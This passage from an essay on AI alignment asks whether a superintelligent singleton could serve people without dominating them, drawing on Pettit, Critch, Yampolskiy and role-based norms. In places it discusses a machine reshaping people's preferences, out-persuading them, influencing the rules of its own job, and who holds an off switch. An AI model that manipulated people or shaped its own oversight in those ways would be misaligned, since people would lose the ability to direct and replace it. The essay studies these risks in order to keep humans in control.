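Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of the privileged rule. The initial rule can still give a machine a motive to change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then score each further day at −10.

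The last and most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person that the machine could bring about would find it at least as good as the machine doing nothing. Warning Ana about the rotten bridge support would probably pass, but in Bob's case the rule allows the machine only to do nothing.

This rule becomes stricter as the machine becomes more powerful. A singleton that could turn Ana into almost anybody would have to satisfy almost every possible Ana, including some who would object to the warning. It is also unclear what would count as doing nothing for a system that runs the flood defences, since leaving the sluice gate where it is can flood a field. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People can help friends whose preferences are changing without a complete theory of how to do it, and machines might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

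### Depending on the machine's goodwill

Even if the singleton always asks Ana first and never tries to change what she wants, she might still lack freedom in the sense that Philip Pettit defended in *Republicanism* (1997). For Pettit, a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, which he calls freedom as non-domination. His usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order, but the slave can do as he likes only because the master lets him. In a later book, Pettit makes the same point with Nora from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose doting husband lets her do nearly everything she wants.

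The singleton's subjects seem to be in Nora's position, since by definition nobody can overrule a singleton. Better predictions and kinder goals would make the singleton less likely to interfere with them, but it would still have the power to do so.

Some critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. They argue that if a master will almost certainly never interfere, the slave loses little freedom through the master's power. This reply fits a machine whose goals could not change better than it fits any husband or king, because the machine would have no moods or heirs. But its subjects would still depend on whoever wrote those goals, and they would have no remedy if the goals contained a mistake.

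Pettit accepts interference when the person interfered with controls it. If a woman gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and the friend has to return it at a day's notice, the friend can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her. A governing machine might likewise interfere with people without dominating them if they could direct, challenge and replace it. An off switch would be part of that control, but only if the right people held it. If one official held it, everybody would depend on that official. If each person could stop any project, Ana's town would never build a flood wall. If a majority decided, her neighbour would depend on the majority's goodwill unless he had a court or some other way to contest its decisions.

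Such an arrangement could keep a singleton, since Bostrom's definition allows a democratic world republic to be one. The republic could employ a superintelligence much as a town employs an engineer, and the people acting together would be the highest authority. A promise from the machine to obey them would not be enough, because if it could withdraw the promise at any time, it would still have the final authority.

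### Protected spheres and separate worlds

Another approach is to reserve some decisions for each person, whatever the machine predicts. Andrew Critch developed a version of this in a 2022 series of essays on boundaries. He divides the world into a living thing's interior, its surroundings and a boundary between them. One part of the boundary takes things in, as the eyes do, and another acts on the surroundings, as the hands do. The boundary is intact to the extent that the surroundings affect the interior only through the first part and information about the interior leaves only through the second.

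On this definition, rewiring Ana's brain would break her boundary, and so would scanning it without her consent, but predicting her from what she says and does would not. Boundaries therefore allow a good deal of modelling while ruling out some of the worst ways to use it. They protect much less against persuasion. A conversation reaches Ana through her eyes and ears in the ordinary way, so a machine that could out-argue world champion debaters might change her mind about almost anything without crossing her boundary.

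Someone also has to decide where one person's sphere ends and another's begins. If the flood wall sends water onto the neighbour's fields, he can say that it intrudes on his sphere, and Ana can reply that forbidding the wall interferes with hers. If the singleton both draws the boundaries and enforces them, people still depend on it.

Protection can also stop people from getting things they would like. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the Ant Hill is a sacred concept that the humans may not alter. They fill the galaxy with laboratories that guard the ants against disease and volcanoes, but they can't take any ants into space, which the ants might have liked, because that would require a slightly different ant hill.

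*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving everyone their own simulated world to avoid conflicts between people. Each world would continually adjust to its owner's values, so Ana could have a river with a flood wall and her neighbour could have one without. Nobody would have to combine their preferences, and people could undo choices they regretted. Yampolskiy assumes that the machine can already work out what each person wants, so his proposal relies fully on premise 1, but it avoids adding preferences together, the step that leads to premise 4.

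The proposal is weakest for preferences about other people, such as Ana's wish for her real daughter to visit. Yampolskiy would let people share a world if they could accept a common set of values, with a "divorce" option, but a shared world would suit each of them less well. If the other inhabitants were instead characters without experiences, the daughter who visited would not be a person. The machine could give them experiences, but it would then have created new people to suit Ana's wishes.

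Yampolskiy suggests it would probably be best for people to forget that they were living in a simulation. Anyone who had forgotten could hardly contest the arrangement. He also acknowledges that a superintelligence would have to run the physical world and divide resources among the simulations. It would control everything each person saw and touched, and it could switch off any of their worlds. Separate worlds would therefore protect Ana from her neighbour but make her more dependent on the singleton than she was in the boatyard.

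### Roles and norms instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that fulfilling preferences is the wrong goal. They think an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, as people expect of a doctor or a judge. They also think everyone with a stake should be able to negotiate and agree on those standards. They imagine many systems in different roles that help people pursue different ends and limit the harm they do to one another, rather than one system that works out what everybody wants.

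A machine might serve as flood warden on Ana's river. It would publish the water levels, maintain the wall at the height the town had agreed on and close unsafe bridges. It would have no authority to decide whether Ana should retire, even if it could predict that she would be glad she had. The warden would need to know a lot about rivers but very little about Ana. It would have no reason to make her easier to satisfy, because it would not be trying to increase her satisfaction.

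This would address much of the first two routes to displacement, but it gives up preference fulfilment in the original sense and depends on agreement. Ana and her neighbour might accept the same warden more easily than the same wall, but they would still have to agree on the wall's height and who could change it. If one of them urgently needed a decision, the other could hold out for better terms. Standards written for familiar situations may also give no guidance in new ones, as the ants found when the fungus arrived.

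The negotiation would need protection from the warden, which could influence the rules of its own job if people drafted and discussed their proposals with it. A town that wanted to stay in charge might have to keep the warden out of those discussions and make sure someone else could run the sluice gates if the town decided to dismiss the warden.
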